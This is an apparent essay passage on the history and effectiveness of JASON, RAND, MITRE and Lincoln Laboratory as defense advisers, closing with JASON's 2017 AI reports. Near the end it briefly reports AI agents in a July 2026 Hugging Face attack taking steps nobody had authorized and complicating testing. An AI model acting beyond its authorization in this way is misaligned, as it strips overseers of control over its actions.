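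Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought JASON's frankness might be the real reason for the decision. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," he told NPR. Nobody has produced evidence that a particular report provoked the decision, and some people doubted that JASON mattered enough to provoke one. A former intelligence official told Defense News about coming across only one JASON study in over a decade, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, regretted the loss of access to scientists with clearances but wanted to know who had used the reports and whether they had helped. Indifference could explain the decision as well as anger does, and JASON was equally vulnerable to both.

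MITRE announced that it was ending its support for the program, as the letter instructed. It was unlikely to refuse, because it depends on the Pentagon for much of its income.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, wanted several JASON studies. On April 25, days before JASON's money ran out, the agency offered it a contract running from June 1 to the end of January 2020. The agency's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, told Congress that the members' expertise was "sound". Her endorsement carries some weight because JASON had often reviewed her agency's programs.

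### Congress steps in

That December, Congress wrote JASON into the annual defense law. Under *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (U.S. Congress, 2019), the defense secretary "shall seek to engage" the group's members for advice "on an ongoing basis". The department had 120 days to seek an arrangement that other agencies could also use, with each agency paying for its own studies and a share of the overhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that Congress gave the job to the Pentagon's acquisition office rather than the research office that had let the contract lapse. Each year, the department must send the armed services and defense spending committees a report on what JASON did and what it cost.

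The secretary must notify those committees 180 days before ending the arrangement, whereas in 2019 the Pentagon gave MITRE three days' notice. A report must explain how the loss would affect defense research and where, and at what price, the department could get comparable advice.

The protection has gaps. "Seek to engage" does not oblige the department to order any studies or ask Congress for money. For fiscal 2021 the department requested nothing for JASON, so the House added $3 million for overhead. The notice period applies when the secretary acts to "terminate" the arrangement. In 2019 the Pentagon's spokesperson said that the department "has not terminated its contract", because it had let the contract expire. A future official could try the same argument, though Congress plainly wrote the provision to prevent a repeat.

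The competition that followed drew one bid, from MITRE. The new contract dates from early 2021. The Pentagon's announcement, printed in Defense Daily, set its maximum value at $46,980,753 and said individual studies could be ordered under it. By spring 2026 the government had committed about $46 million, 98% of the maximum, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov. The site also lists orders that would total about $52 million if fully funded, so either the Pentagon has raised the limit or the record contains an error.

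### Who runs JASON now

On May 21, 2026, Washington Headquarters Services, which buys services for the Pentagon, asked which organizations might want to manage JASON next. Its notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, did not itself invite bids. The agency gave August 27, 2026 as the end of MITRE's contract and described JASON as a group of "approximately 70 world-class scholars", compared with 40 to 50 members in 2002.

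The Pentagon intends to let only FFRDCs and UARCs compete to manage JASON, "due to the need for unbiased research". The winner would not do the research, but would arrange at least four meetings a year, handle the money, prepare study proposals and coordinate the reports. It would also manage clearances and run a secure facility for the most sensitive intelligence material, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). The restriction makes sense because a defense company in that position would see which technologies worried each agency and could shape how the proposals described them. It protects JASON from a biased manager but does not address the members' own interests.

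MITRE has most likely continued to run JASON since August 27. The Pentagon gave MITRE a program management order worth up to $7.0 million that runs from March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). The contractor normally completes orders placed before such a contract closes. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a successor or ended the order early.

Agencies could order studies under the contract until August 27, after an extension from March 31. Unless the Pentagon has extended that deadline again or signed a new contract, members can finish the studies already ordered, but agencies have no simple way to pay for new ones. A similar gap in contracting nearly closed the group in spring 2019.

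### Compared with an FFRDC and an advisory committee

| | JASON | FFRDC | Federal advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the advisers | The members, through a steering committee | The operator hires them; the sponsor picks the operator | Usually the agency, which must balance their views |
| Time | About six weeks each summer and a few short meetings | Full-time, all year | A few meetings a year |
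| Secrecy | Cleared members; no public list; the sponsor controls release | Cleared staff and special access; the sponsor controls release | Mostly open meetings and records, with closed sessions for secrets |
| Money | Study orders through one contract, roughly $7 million to $9 million a year | Long-term funding; $24 million to $1.4 billion a year for the centers of RAND, MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory | A small agency budget; most members are volunteers |
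| How it can end | The contract lapses, or the Pentagon ends it after 180 days' notice | The sponsor declines to renew, which is rare | The agency or the president can close it, unless a law requires it |

An advisory committee is the easiest of the three to close. The administration ended 150 committees at science agencies in 2025, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cited in KNAU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), an NPR report. One of them, on long COVID, closed "effective immediately" before it had met. The White House called the committees it had dissolved redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. An FFRDC is the hardest to close, because its sponsor would lose thousands of trained staff or years of accumulated knowledge. JASON has a legal notice period that most committees lack, but it is so small that an agency could lose it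 without much immediate inconvenience.

MITRE also manages Project Meridian, whose leaders the defense secretary chose, and comparing it with JASON shows how much depends on who picks the members. The watchdog groups suing over Meridian count 19 people from the private sector among its 21 members, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026). Both panels meet in private, but no agency chooses JASON's members. That probably helps keep JASON outside FACA, because courts test for government control. JASON would have had a weaker claim to that exemption if it had accepted DARPA's three candidates in 2002, two of whom were technology executives.

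## How good the advice was, and whether it was followed

JASON's freedom to choose its members and an FFRDC's ban on selling products matter only if the government gets better advice as a result. Three tests of advice are easy to confuse:

- **Correctness:** the finding held up against later evidence.
- **Candor:** the advisers told the sponsor what it did not want to hear, when the evidence required it.
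- **Influence:** somebody made a different decision because of the advice.

Whether advice was right is a separate question from whether it influenced the sponsor. An adviser's candor can be judged only when the evidence conflicts with the sponsor's wishes. When the sponsor is right, advisers who agree have done nothing wrong, but their agreement does not show that they would have spoken up if the sponsor had been wrong. Influence is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the sponsor would have done without the advice.

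RAND, Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE and JASON have each left enough of a public record outside AI to try the tests on.

### Bombers, and the missiles that followed

In the summer of 1951 the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND how best to base its bombers. The new B-47 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling, so the Air Force planned to operate it from overseas bases in wartime. Albert Wohlstetter led the study. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered how far each base was from its targets, from good entry points into Soviet defenses, from its own supplies, and from the places the enemy could attack it from. Bases close to Soviet targets were also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. The report compared the cost of several basing systems, including the bombers each would lose on the ground,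 and recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for brief refueling stops.

This contradicted the Air Force's plans. Its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had publicly argued for closer bases. He told Senate committees that a bomber refueled two or three times in the air could fly only two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, according to RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*. He estimated that the Air Force would then have to be five or six times as large. His figures favor close bases in a war lasting several months, but if a few days of atomic attacks settled the war, the number of bombers that survived to fly one mission would matter more.

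Vandenberg still wanted RAND's answer. By RAND's account, he asked for the work to go faster in 1952, and the team briefed it widely after finishing in 1953. The Air Force accepted the main recommendation. It was already buying aerial tankers, and the longer-range B-52 was on its way, so it would probably have brought its bombers home eventually, but RAND probably made that happen sooner. No war tested the answer, and officers kept debating the value of overseas bases. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a 1960 reply to a critic, Wohlstetter called those bases "indispensable" and said he had dealt at length with only one of their uses.

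Lincoln Laboratory worked on defense against Soviet bombers. Because radar travels in nearly straight lines and the earth curves, low-flying planes could fly below the coverage of a few large stations. Many small radars could close the gaps, but crews with telephones and plotting boards could not combine so many reports in time. Lincoln's engineers proposed sending the reports over telephone lines to a computer that would track each aircraft and direct fighters toward it. In 1953 they showed that this could work, using radars around Cape Cod and an experimental MIT computer, and the project led to the SAGE air defense system.

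SAGE was a great engineering success. It required a computer that responded to events as they happened and almost never stopped, at a time when most machines processed one batch of calculations after another. Lincoln's engineers used a new kind of memory made of tiny magnetic rings, which became standard in computers and remained so until the 1970s. Operators could select aircraft on a screen with a light-sensing gun. Air traffic control and airline reservation systems later drew on the same techniques.

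SAGE's value as a defense is doubtful. Estimates of its cost range from about $8 billion to $12 billion in early-1960s dollars, more than the country had spent on the atomic bomb. The first center opened in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its centers were not built to survive them. Large exercises in the early 1960s suggested that most bombers would have got through too, though the military kept those results secret for decades. The Air Force built a reduced network and ran parts of it until the early 1980s.

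In 1951 bombers were the real threat, so Lincoln can't fairly be blamed for answering the question the Air Force asked. But the laboratory that designed the system was also one of the Air Force's main sources of advice about it. In 1953 the Air Force dropped a competing design from the University of Michigan. Although Lincoln had no product to sell, it had a stake in its own design, and the FFRDC rules do little about that.

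RAND was quicker than Lincoln to see that its own advice would become outdated. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned colleagues in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned or recommended for the bombers in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile. The paper was tentative and for RAND's use only, but RAND went on to study the problem. Its analysts could change their minds more easily than Lincoln could, because Lincoln had hundreds of engineers building its air defense system.

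### Vietnam

In late 1963 Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had worked on the bomber study, found money for RAND to study why people joined the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam. According to reviews of a history that RAND commissioned (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010, *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*), Joseph Zasloff first wrote a paper from his desk in Washington supporting the accepted view that North Vietnam controlled the insurgency. In 1964 he and John Donnell interviewed captured insurgents and reached a very different conclusion.

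The prisoners were disciplined and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. The two researchers found that American and South Vietnamese firepower was driving villagers to the insurgents, who already governed a significant part of the countryside. They said so in person to General William Westmoreland, the American commander, and then to officials in Washington. The Pentagon's international security office sponsored their report, *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965), which appeared in March 1965, the month the first American ground combat troops landed.

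RAND's report was candid, and most of its findings have held up, but it had almost no influence. George Ball, the under secretary of state, cited it that summer when he urged his colleagues to cut their losses, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. Ball was the only one of President Johnson's senior advisers on Vietnam to argue for de-escalation. McNamara, the defense secretary, recommended increasing the force from 16 battalions to 44. Brigham, a historian, calls the report "a bombshell that produced no damage". He thinks McNamara and others shared its pessimism but saw no way to use the report, since it gave Johnson no alternative to sending more troops.

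Some RAND managers decided the work had to be more "actionable". They gave the project to Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, who soon claimed that bombing did not turn villagers into insurgents and that the United States should use air power more effectively. RAND's research budget for Vietnam then rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Colleagues attacked Gouré's methods and findings, and RAND eventually removed him as head of the project.

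The war was growing and research spending would probably have grown with it, so this does not prove that the Air Force bought a conclusion. However, RAND gained little from a report that was correct but unwelcome, and it received a great deal of money after a welcome one that historians now reject. RAND's own staff caught the problem, but only after officials had heard the message they preferred.

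#### JASON's bombing study and the sensor barrier

By the spring of 1966 McNamara had lost faith in Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam. That January Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, had suggested a barrier of mines, wire and strongpoints to stop men and supplies moving south. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said the barrier would take six or seven divisions to secure the ground and up to four years to build. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), McNamara still asked JASON whether the barrier was feasible. Forty-seven JASON members and 20 analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the question that summer.

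The group concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war at its current level. The supplies came from China and the Soviet Union, North Vietnam was not the bottleneck on the routes, and foreign aid more than made up for the damage. The group did not expect mining the harbors or flying more missions to change this. It acknowledged that it had only "sharpened" what the intelligence agencies were reporting. In March the CIA had judged that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the flow of supplies.

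JASON was therefore probably right about the bombing, but it had discovered little new. Whether it was candid depends on who counts as the sponsor. The generals did not welcome the finding, but McNamara, who had asked for the study, did. A former Pentagon analyst, in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Ripple Salvo… #203… Rolling Thunder Gets A…. D+…*, accuses McNamara of using famous scientists to sell an idea he already had. The same post quotes the opposite judgment from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, whose writers thought JASON's views "must have exercised a powerful influence" on him.

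McNamara appointed a general to build the barrier on September 15, 1966, about two weeks after he received JASON's study and before the Joint Chiefs had responded to it. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, sent that October with JASON's findings attached, recommended a barrier costing about $1 billion. It also opposed any increase in the bombing, which had tripled since the end of 1965 to 12,000 missions a month. JASON most likely gave McNamara authority to act on doubts he already had about the bombing. Johnson still continued bombing the North until 1968.

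The barrier itself was less successful. JASON had expected to use components that were "currently available or nearly available" and thought the barrier might be in place in about a year. The sensors, the equipment for monitoring them and the methods for dropping them from aircraft all needed more development. But JASON's schedule estimate was not far off for the part in Laos, where aircraft began relaying signals from the sensors 14 months after McNamara gave his approval.

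In South Vietnam, the Marines who had to build the barrier opposed it. The sensors intended for it went to the besieged base at Khe Sanh in January 1968 and worked well there, but work on the barrier never resumed. The part in Laos, known as Igloo White, continued. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the supply routes, and computers in Thailand processed the signals to direct air strikes.

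According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strikes hit many trucks, but many others got through. The Air Force claimed 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, so the true number remains uncertain. The North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to confuse the sensors, and in 1972 their tanks came down the trail undetected.

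JASON's physicists had a sound idea for detecting trucks, but detecting them was easier than stopping an enemy who adapted. JASON may not deserve all the credit or blame, since Freeman Dyson, a JASON member, later said that a separate group called "Jason East" had done the barrier work. Treating the barrier as proof that the technology was bad would also be risky. *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, opens with a caution that "what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another".

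#### The nuclear study nobody asked for

In the spring of 1966, Dyson heard a senior military adviser remark that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson, Gomer and two other scientists were appalled and decided to work out what would happen. Their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, evaluated the military consequences of using small nuclear weapons in the war. It examined possible targets and then how the enemy could retaliate with such weapons, for example against the harbor at Da Nang or an American helicopter base.

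JASON's study of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia found that they would offer no military advantage "commensurate with" the political harm, according to Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. The study also concluded that the political effects of using them first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (excerpted in Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*). A conventional FFRDC would have found it hard to do this study, because its sponsor would have had to approve the task.

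Nobody knows whether the report had any influence. In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson identified the official as General Maxwell Taylor and said he did not know whether Taylor had been serious. No president used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but Johnson had strong reasons unrelated to JASON for not using them.

Secrecy also misled people about the study. Its title and authors became public but its contents did not. Steven Weinberg, one of the four authors, recalls in *Making the Case Against Calamity* that people naturally drew the wrong conclusion from the title. The episode caused him "some grief". The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for the text, which became public in 2003.

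#### The Pentagon Papers

McNamara commissioned the secret history of the Vietnam War in June 1967, when he no longer believed in the policies he had helped make. Correll (2007) doubts McNamara's later explanation that he only wanted to preserve a record for researchers. Several RAND analysts helped write the history, and RAND held a copy. Daniel Ellsberg, one of those analysts, photocopied it with a former colleague, Anthony Russo, and gave it to the press, which published it in 1971.

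The history showed the public that officials had doubted the war while defending it, but it came too late to change the decisions it described. Because Ellsberg had broken RAND's rules and the government's, the Pentagon had the Air Force take control of the classified files at RAND. Rowen, by then RAND's president, soon left his post.

The leak gave sponsors a reason to limit outside advisers' access to secrets, but it was also one of the few ways the public could learn what the advisers had known. If Zasloff and Donnell's findings had received as much attention in 1965 as Ellsberg's papers did in 1971, Congress might have asked harder questions before the war grew, though this would not necessarily have changed the war's course. Marilyn Young, another historian in the roundtable, argues that officials from Kennedy's time to Nixon's knew or could easily have learned what was wrong, and that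 "it made no difference".

### Nuclear testing in 1995

Three decades later, the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests and had to decide whether the ban should allow very small ones. The Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, asked JASON whether such tests would add much to confidence in the existing weapons.

A modern warhead begins with a fission bomb called the primary. As the primary explodes, gas inside it undergoes fusion and greatly increases its power, a step called boosting. The primary then ignites a second stage. Some in the government wanted to allow tests of up to about 500 tons of explosive force, enough to watch boosting begin. Others wanted "hydronuclear" tests, with a nuclear yield below that of four pounds of TNT.

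In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reviewed each type of weapon the country planned to keep, including its past faults and its margin, the gap between the lowest yield engineers expected from the primary and the lowest yield it needed to produce. They could draw on more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about 150 of them tests of modern weapons in the previous 20 years. They concluded that the weapons were safe and reliable. Earlier faults that had required tests to resolve came mainly from incomplete design work, and the group was persuaded that the laboratories had corrected them.

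They then considered small tests. A 500-ton test might show that today's primary works, but not that a primary rebuilt 20 years later with slightly different parts would work. The country would therefore have to keep testing indefinitely, and the ban would become a limit on the size of tests. Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, adds that small tests could mislead. If the first stage of boosting is less sensitive to defects than the full explosion, a small test could miss a real problem. If it is more sensitive, the test could make a good weapon look bad and lead to a redesign that needed a larger test.

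Hydronuclear tests were even less useful for maintaining the weapons, because engineers would have to alter a warhead drastically to keep the yield so low. JASON recommended inspecting the weapons more closely, replacing aging parts and increasing the margins, for example by changing the boost gas more often.

Sidney Drell, the physicist who led the JASON study, recruited four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full authors, including two designers of primaries. They signed conclusions that gave their former laboratories less reason to test nuclear weapons. Even so, one senator looked forward in the Congressional Record to a later report "written by real nuclear weapons experts".

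The timing suggests that the scientists' advice influenced Clinton's decision. They agreed on their conclusions by mid-July, and Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories over the next few weeks. The Energy Department released the summary on August 4, after a senator had read part of it aloud to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. On August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear tests of any size (Clinton, 1995, *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*).

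But Clinton did not mention JASON. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that the weapons could be maintained without tests. The Independent reported that he had overruled his Pentagon advisers, while officials told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the decision fitted a pledge he had made in January. He might well have chosen a total ban without JASON, but its study probably made that choice easier by weakening the claim that small tests were necessary for safety. JASON may also have influenced the directors whose assurances he relied on.

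Opponents of the decision also cited the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed to JASON's view that inspectors would need on-site access to monitor compliance with a limit at very low yields, but JASON also said that it had not studied monitoring in detail.

Later experience has supported the main finding: the laboratories certified the weapons every year for the next three decades without nuclear explosions. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

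### MITRE's standards for aircraft and software

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Engineers spent the next two decades looking for a device that would warn pilots of a collision without help from the ground. Many of the proposed devices worked only if both aircraft carried them, so the first airline to buy one would gain almost nothing.

In the 1970s, MITRE engineers working for the FAA designed a way to avoid midair collisions using transponders, the radios many aircraft already used to answer ground radar. One aircraft could send a signal to another and work out the distance between them from the time the reply took. Repeated measurements gave the closing speed, and dividing the distance by that speed gave the time left. Two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, have 40 seconds. The resulting system, TCAS, first alerts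 the pilots to nearby traffic and then tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, their computers coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. MITRE developed much of the logic, and Lincoln Laboratory worked on tracking the other aircraft.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1981, but Congress required it on large airliners only after another collision killed 82 people near Los Angeles in 1986. American airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it by the end of 1993. Airlines might have waited much longer without the crash, but Congress had a proven system to require only because of the years of engineering that came before.

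The system also had faults that appeared only in use. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. Authorities afterward made clearer that pilots should follow TCAS, and engineers improved how it reverses an instruction when one aircraft does not comply. TCAS also stops giving climb and descend instructions close to the ground. In the 2025 collision near Washington, the jet's crew received a traffic alert but no instruction to avoid the helicopter.

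In the 1990s, security companies used different names for the same software flaw, so a customer with two scanning programs could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. In 1999 MITRE started Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each known flaw a number. It began with 321 entries and had more than 250,000 by 2025. Hundreds of organizations, including major software companies, now assign the numbers.

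MITRE's independence from sellers helped because companies would not readily have let a competitor name their flaws, but it did not protect MITRE from its sponsor. On April 15, 2025, a MITRE vice president warned the catalog's board that the contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would expire the next day. Security teams around the world risked losing the numbers they used to discuss urgent repairs. The agency extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation to reduce the catalog's dependence on one government, which had caused little public alarm for 25 years.

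### The cases side by side

Several entries in the table are judgments based on thin evidence. "Sponsor" means the official or agency that asked for the work, where there was one.

| Case | Question | Correct? | Against the sponsor's wishes? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, bomber bases | Where should bombers operate from? | Sound for the 1950s, untested in war | Yes, against existing plans | Probably hastened it |
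| Lincoln, SAGE | Can a computer direct air defense? | Yes as engineering, doubtful as a defense | Little conflict | Yes, at great cost |
| RAND, Viet Cong morale, 1964–65 | Why do people join? | Largely yes | Yes | No |
| RAND, Gouré's follow-up | Where are the insurgents weak? | No, on air power | No | Budget rose; effect on the war unclear |
| JASON, bombing | Is the bombing working? | Very probably | Against the generals, not McNamara | Strengthened McNamara's case; the bombing went on |
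| JASON, sensor barrier | Can sensors and mines stop supplies? | Detected trucks, did not stop them | No | Yes |
| JASON, tactical nuclear weapons | Would they help in Vietnam? | Plausible, never tested | Nobody asked for it | Unknown |
| JASON, nuclear testing | Are small tests needed? | Yes, on later experience | Against advocates of testing | Probably helped |
| MITRE, TCAS | Can aircraft avoid collisions unaided? | Yes, with later corrections | Little conflict | Yes, after a crash |
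| MITRE, CVE | Can everyone use one list of flaws? | Yes | Little conflict | Yes, it became standard |

Advice had the clearest influence when powerful people already wanted it. McNamara got the barrier he wanted, while Ball lost his argument even though RAND's evidence supported him. The bomber-basing and nuclear-testing studies are the best examples of unwelcome advice that had an effect, and in both cases a top official was open to it.

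### Why the record is hard to judge

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample of thousands of studies. The organizations also advertise their successes. MITRE readily mentions TCAS and CVE in its accounts of itself, but probably no organization would mention a dull study that misled an office for a year. RAND deserves some credit for commissioning a history that includes Gouré, although its author, Mai Elliott, had no security clearance and found that RAND had destroyed much of its correspondence from the period.

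Secrecy hides both good and bad advice. A center may have stopped a foolish weapon, or endorsed one, without the public knowing. The public learned of JASON's nuclear study through a request that took 19 years, and of much of the official debate over Vietnam through a leak. Requests and leaks are a poor basis for evaluating advice, and they favor episodes dramatic enough for someone to pursue.

GAO found sparse performance data, but sponsors could supply better evidence. An agency could write down the decision it intends to make before a study begins, then compare it with what it does afterward. The comparison would be imperfect because other events also change minds, but it would show more about the study's influence than a customer survey does.

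### Do AI questions have the features that helped?

The advice was best when the question was about physical things, the science was stable, and the advisers could see the data. All three conditions held for the 1995 study. The warheads were objects with known designs, the government owned the test results, and JASON assumed that the country would develop no new designs. TCAS depended on distance and closing speed, which do not change when an airline buys a new aircraft.

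An adviser can use physics to work out roughly how much electricity a data center uses, or whether a chip could reveal where it is operating. Experiments can settle other AI questions, such as whether a particular model can break into a particular test network. But the question of how millions of people will use a model, or how a foreign government will respond to its release, is closer to Zasloff's question about why villagers joined the Viet Cong. Good interviews helped him more than equations would have, and JASON avoids that kind of work.

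AI science is also much less stable. JASON had 50 years of experience with weapons that would stay largely the same, while an AI developer can replace or retrain a model within months. A finding about one version may not hold for the next, and no theory lets a tester predict a new model's abilities as reliably as physics predicts the flight of an aircraft. SAGE's purpose changed during the years it took to build, and an AI adviser could face the same problem before finishing a report.

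Good technical advice is harder to give when opponents adapt. The barrier in Laos failed partly because people found ways around it, and people trying to misuse an AI model will look for ways around its safeguards. Unlike a warhead, which does not react to being inspected, the model can also complicate the test, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

Shared data is the condition governments and companies could do most to create. In 1995 JASON needed only the sponsor's permission to see the relevant records, because the weapons belonged to the government. AI developers own the records needed to answer the hardest questions about AI.

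CVE may be the easiest of these successes to imitate, because it required a neutral keeper and companies willing to use the same numbers, rather than predictions from MITRE. A similar catalog of AI failures would help developers and customers recognize when they had seen the same problem. But its entries would be harder to define. A software flaw usually has a location in the code and a repair that removes it, while a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can be reworded in countless ways, and retraining may fix some versions but not others.

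## What these bodies have said and done about AI

JASON took up AI in the summer of 2016, a few months after Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted advice on artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. JASON published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* in January 2017. The field changed so much over the next few years that it is now possible to check most of what JASON said.

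### JASON on general AI

The officials who wrote JASON's instructions assumed that the department "must develop the science base" for AGI, and they asked four yes-or-no questions. The first was whether there had been the breakthroughs needed for a machine to acquire knowledge of any kind. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no," because progress was still coming one subject at a time. The second was whether machines could reason and plan in large, uncertain settings. JASON said they could in a few, such as city driving, but did not think general intelligence was involved. The third was whether anyone understood human social thinking well enough to build machines that people would trust. JASON said no, though it saw promise in systems that keep track of a user's goals. The last was whether anyone could check that AI agents would do what their makers wanted, and JASON called the methods for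 doing so immature.

JASON therefore told its sponsor that the premise was wrong. It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI and significantly on AI that helps people do their jobs. This advice was candid by the tests used for the earlier cases, but the part about AGI looks poor in hindsight.

JASON's reasoning was sensible for 2016. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue computer won at chess, a New York Times article predicted that a machine beating a human Go champion would be a sign of real intelligence. AlphaGo later beat one by combining neural networks with an enormous search through possible moves, but it could do nothing else. JASON concluded that machines kept mastering tasks once thought to need general intelligence without becoming any more general. It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks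 on large amounts of data.

One of JASON's examples was a street scene with an accordion player and a passerby. JASON wrote that no machine could yet discuss whether the passerby would put money in the player's tip bag, but that it was "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with a large enough collection of data on human behavior. Ordinary chatbots now discuss pictures like this, largely because they were trained on more data.

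JASON also thought that, except in special cases, deep learning depended on labeled data, such as pictures that a person has marked with the right answer. Labels are expensive, so this looked like a limit on growth. A system that learns to predict the next word of a text doesn't need them, because the right answer is already in the text. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, five months after JASON's report. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each task. People still dispute whether any system counts as AGI, but AI was no longer advancing one subject at a time.

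JASON described deep learning as a "dogma" whose followers used very large networks, tried to learn everything from data, and did not much question how a successful solution worked. It expected deep learning to become one part of more complicated systems, and recommended continued attention to other methods, including statistical models that make explicit assumptions and need less data. JASON was partly right, since developers do combine language models with trial-and-error training, search and other software. But deep learning's followers were more accurate than their critics about what scale would achieve.

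JASON's judgment about reliability has held up best. It said deep learning was weak on the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. A network with millions of internal values has boundaries too intricate to picture, so engineers have little intuition about where it will fail. An image-captioning program might describe most pictures well but make a mistake no person would. JASON told the Pentagon that average error rates were not enough, because some errors are much worse than others, and that testers would have to "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior". Evaluators of frontier models now spend much of their time doing this.

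JASON was also right that AI models would need regular retraining, which the Pentagon's purchasing system would have to allow for, and that only large organizations with a lot of data and computing power could do the most advanced research. The second finding was awkward for JASON because most of its members are professors.

JASON contradicted itself on self-driving cars. It wrote in its summary that policy was holding them back more than technology, but warned in a later chapter that driverless military vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work, citing problems such as snow, outdated lane markings, careless children and windblown garbage cans. Busy officials were more likely to have read the summary, but the later chapter was closer to the truth. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part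 of the Phoenix area.

JASON's treatment of catastrophic risk is harder to judge. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter about the benefits and pitfalls of AI. JASON wrote in 2017 that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed", largely because no machine had long-term goals of its own. No such catastrophe has happened, so JASON hasn't been proven wrong. But AI agents now work on a task for hours, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took steps that nobody had authorized. Because people had given them the task, this was not independent intent in JASON's sense, but it came much closer than a reader of the 2017 report would have expected.

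#### Whom JASON heard

JASON lists 17 speakers, who gave talks on three days in June and July 2016. Nine were professors, seven were officials from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, and one, Peter Norvig, worked at Google. No one from OpenAI, then about six months old, or DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, was on the list. All the talks were unclassified, and the study covered only basic research, so JASON heard nothing about the Pentagon's own AI programs.

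Hearing from more company speakers might not have changed JASON's conclusion. Few people in industry expected language models to improve as quickly as they did, and in 2016 companies published much of their best research. JASON also heard from Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who took AGI seriously, had signed the open letter, and spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. The mistake looks more like one of judgment than of access, and many others made it. It would be harder to excuse a short list of company speakers in a study today, because developers know things about unreleased models that professors do not.

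#### After 2017

JASON's second public report on AI, in December 2017, was for the Department of Health and Human Services, which had asked how AI would shape health care over the next ten years. JASON concluded that the advances were "significant and real", according to the department's *Hype to Reality*, and gave three reasons the time was right: frustration with existing medical systems, the spread of networked devices, and the habit of using services such as Amazon's at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* (2018) quotes JASON's suggestion that people might one day check their own cancer markers weekly by phone, and notes that AI also brought new opportunities for deception.

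With about a year of the ten-year period left, doctors widely use AI to read medical images, an area in which JASON had already seen programs match dermatologists at spotting skin cancer. Weekly cancer checks by phone have not become routine, but JASON had said only that one could imagine them.

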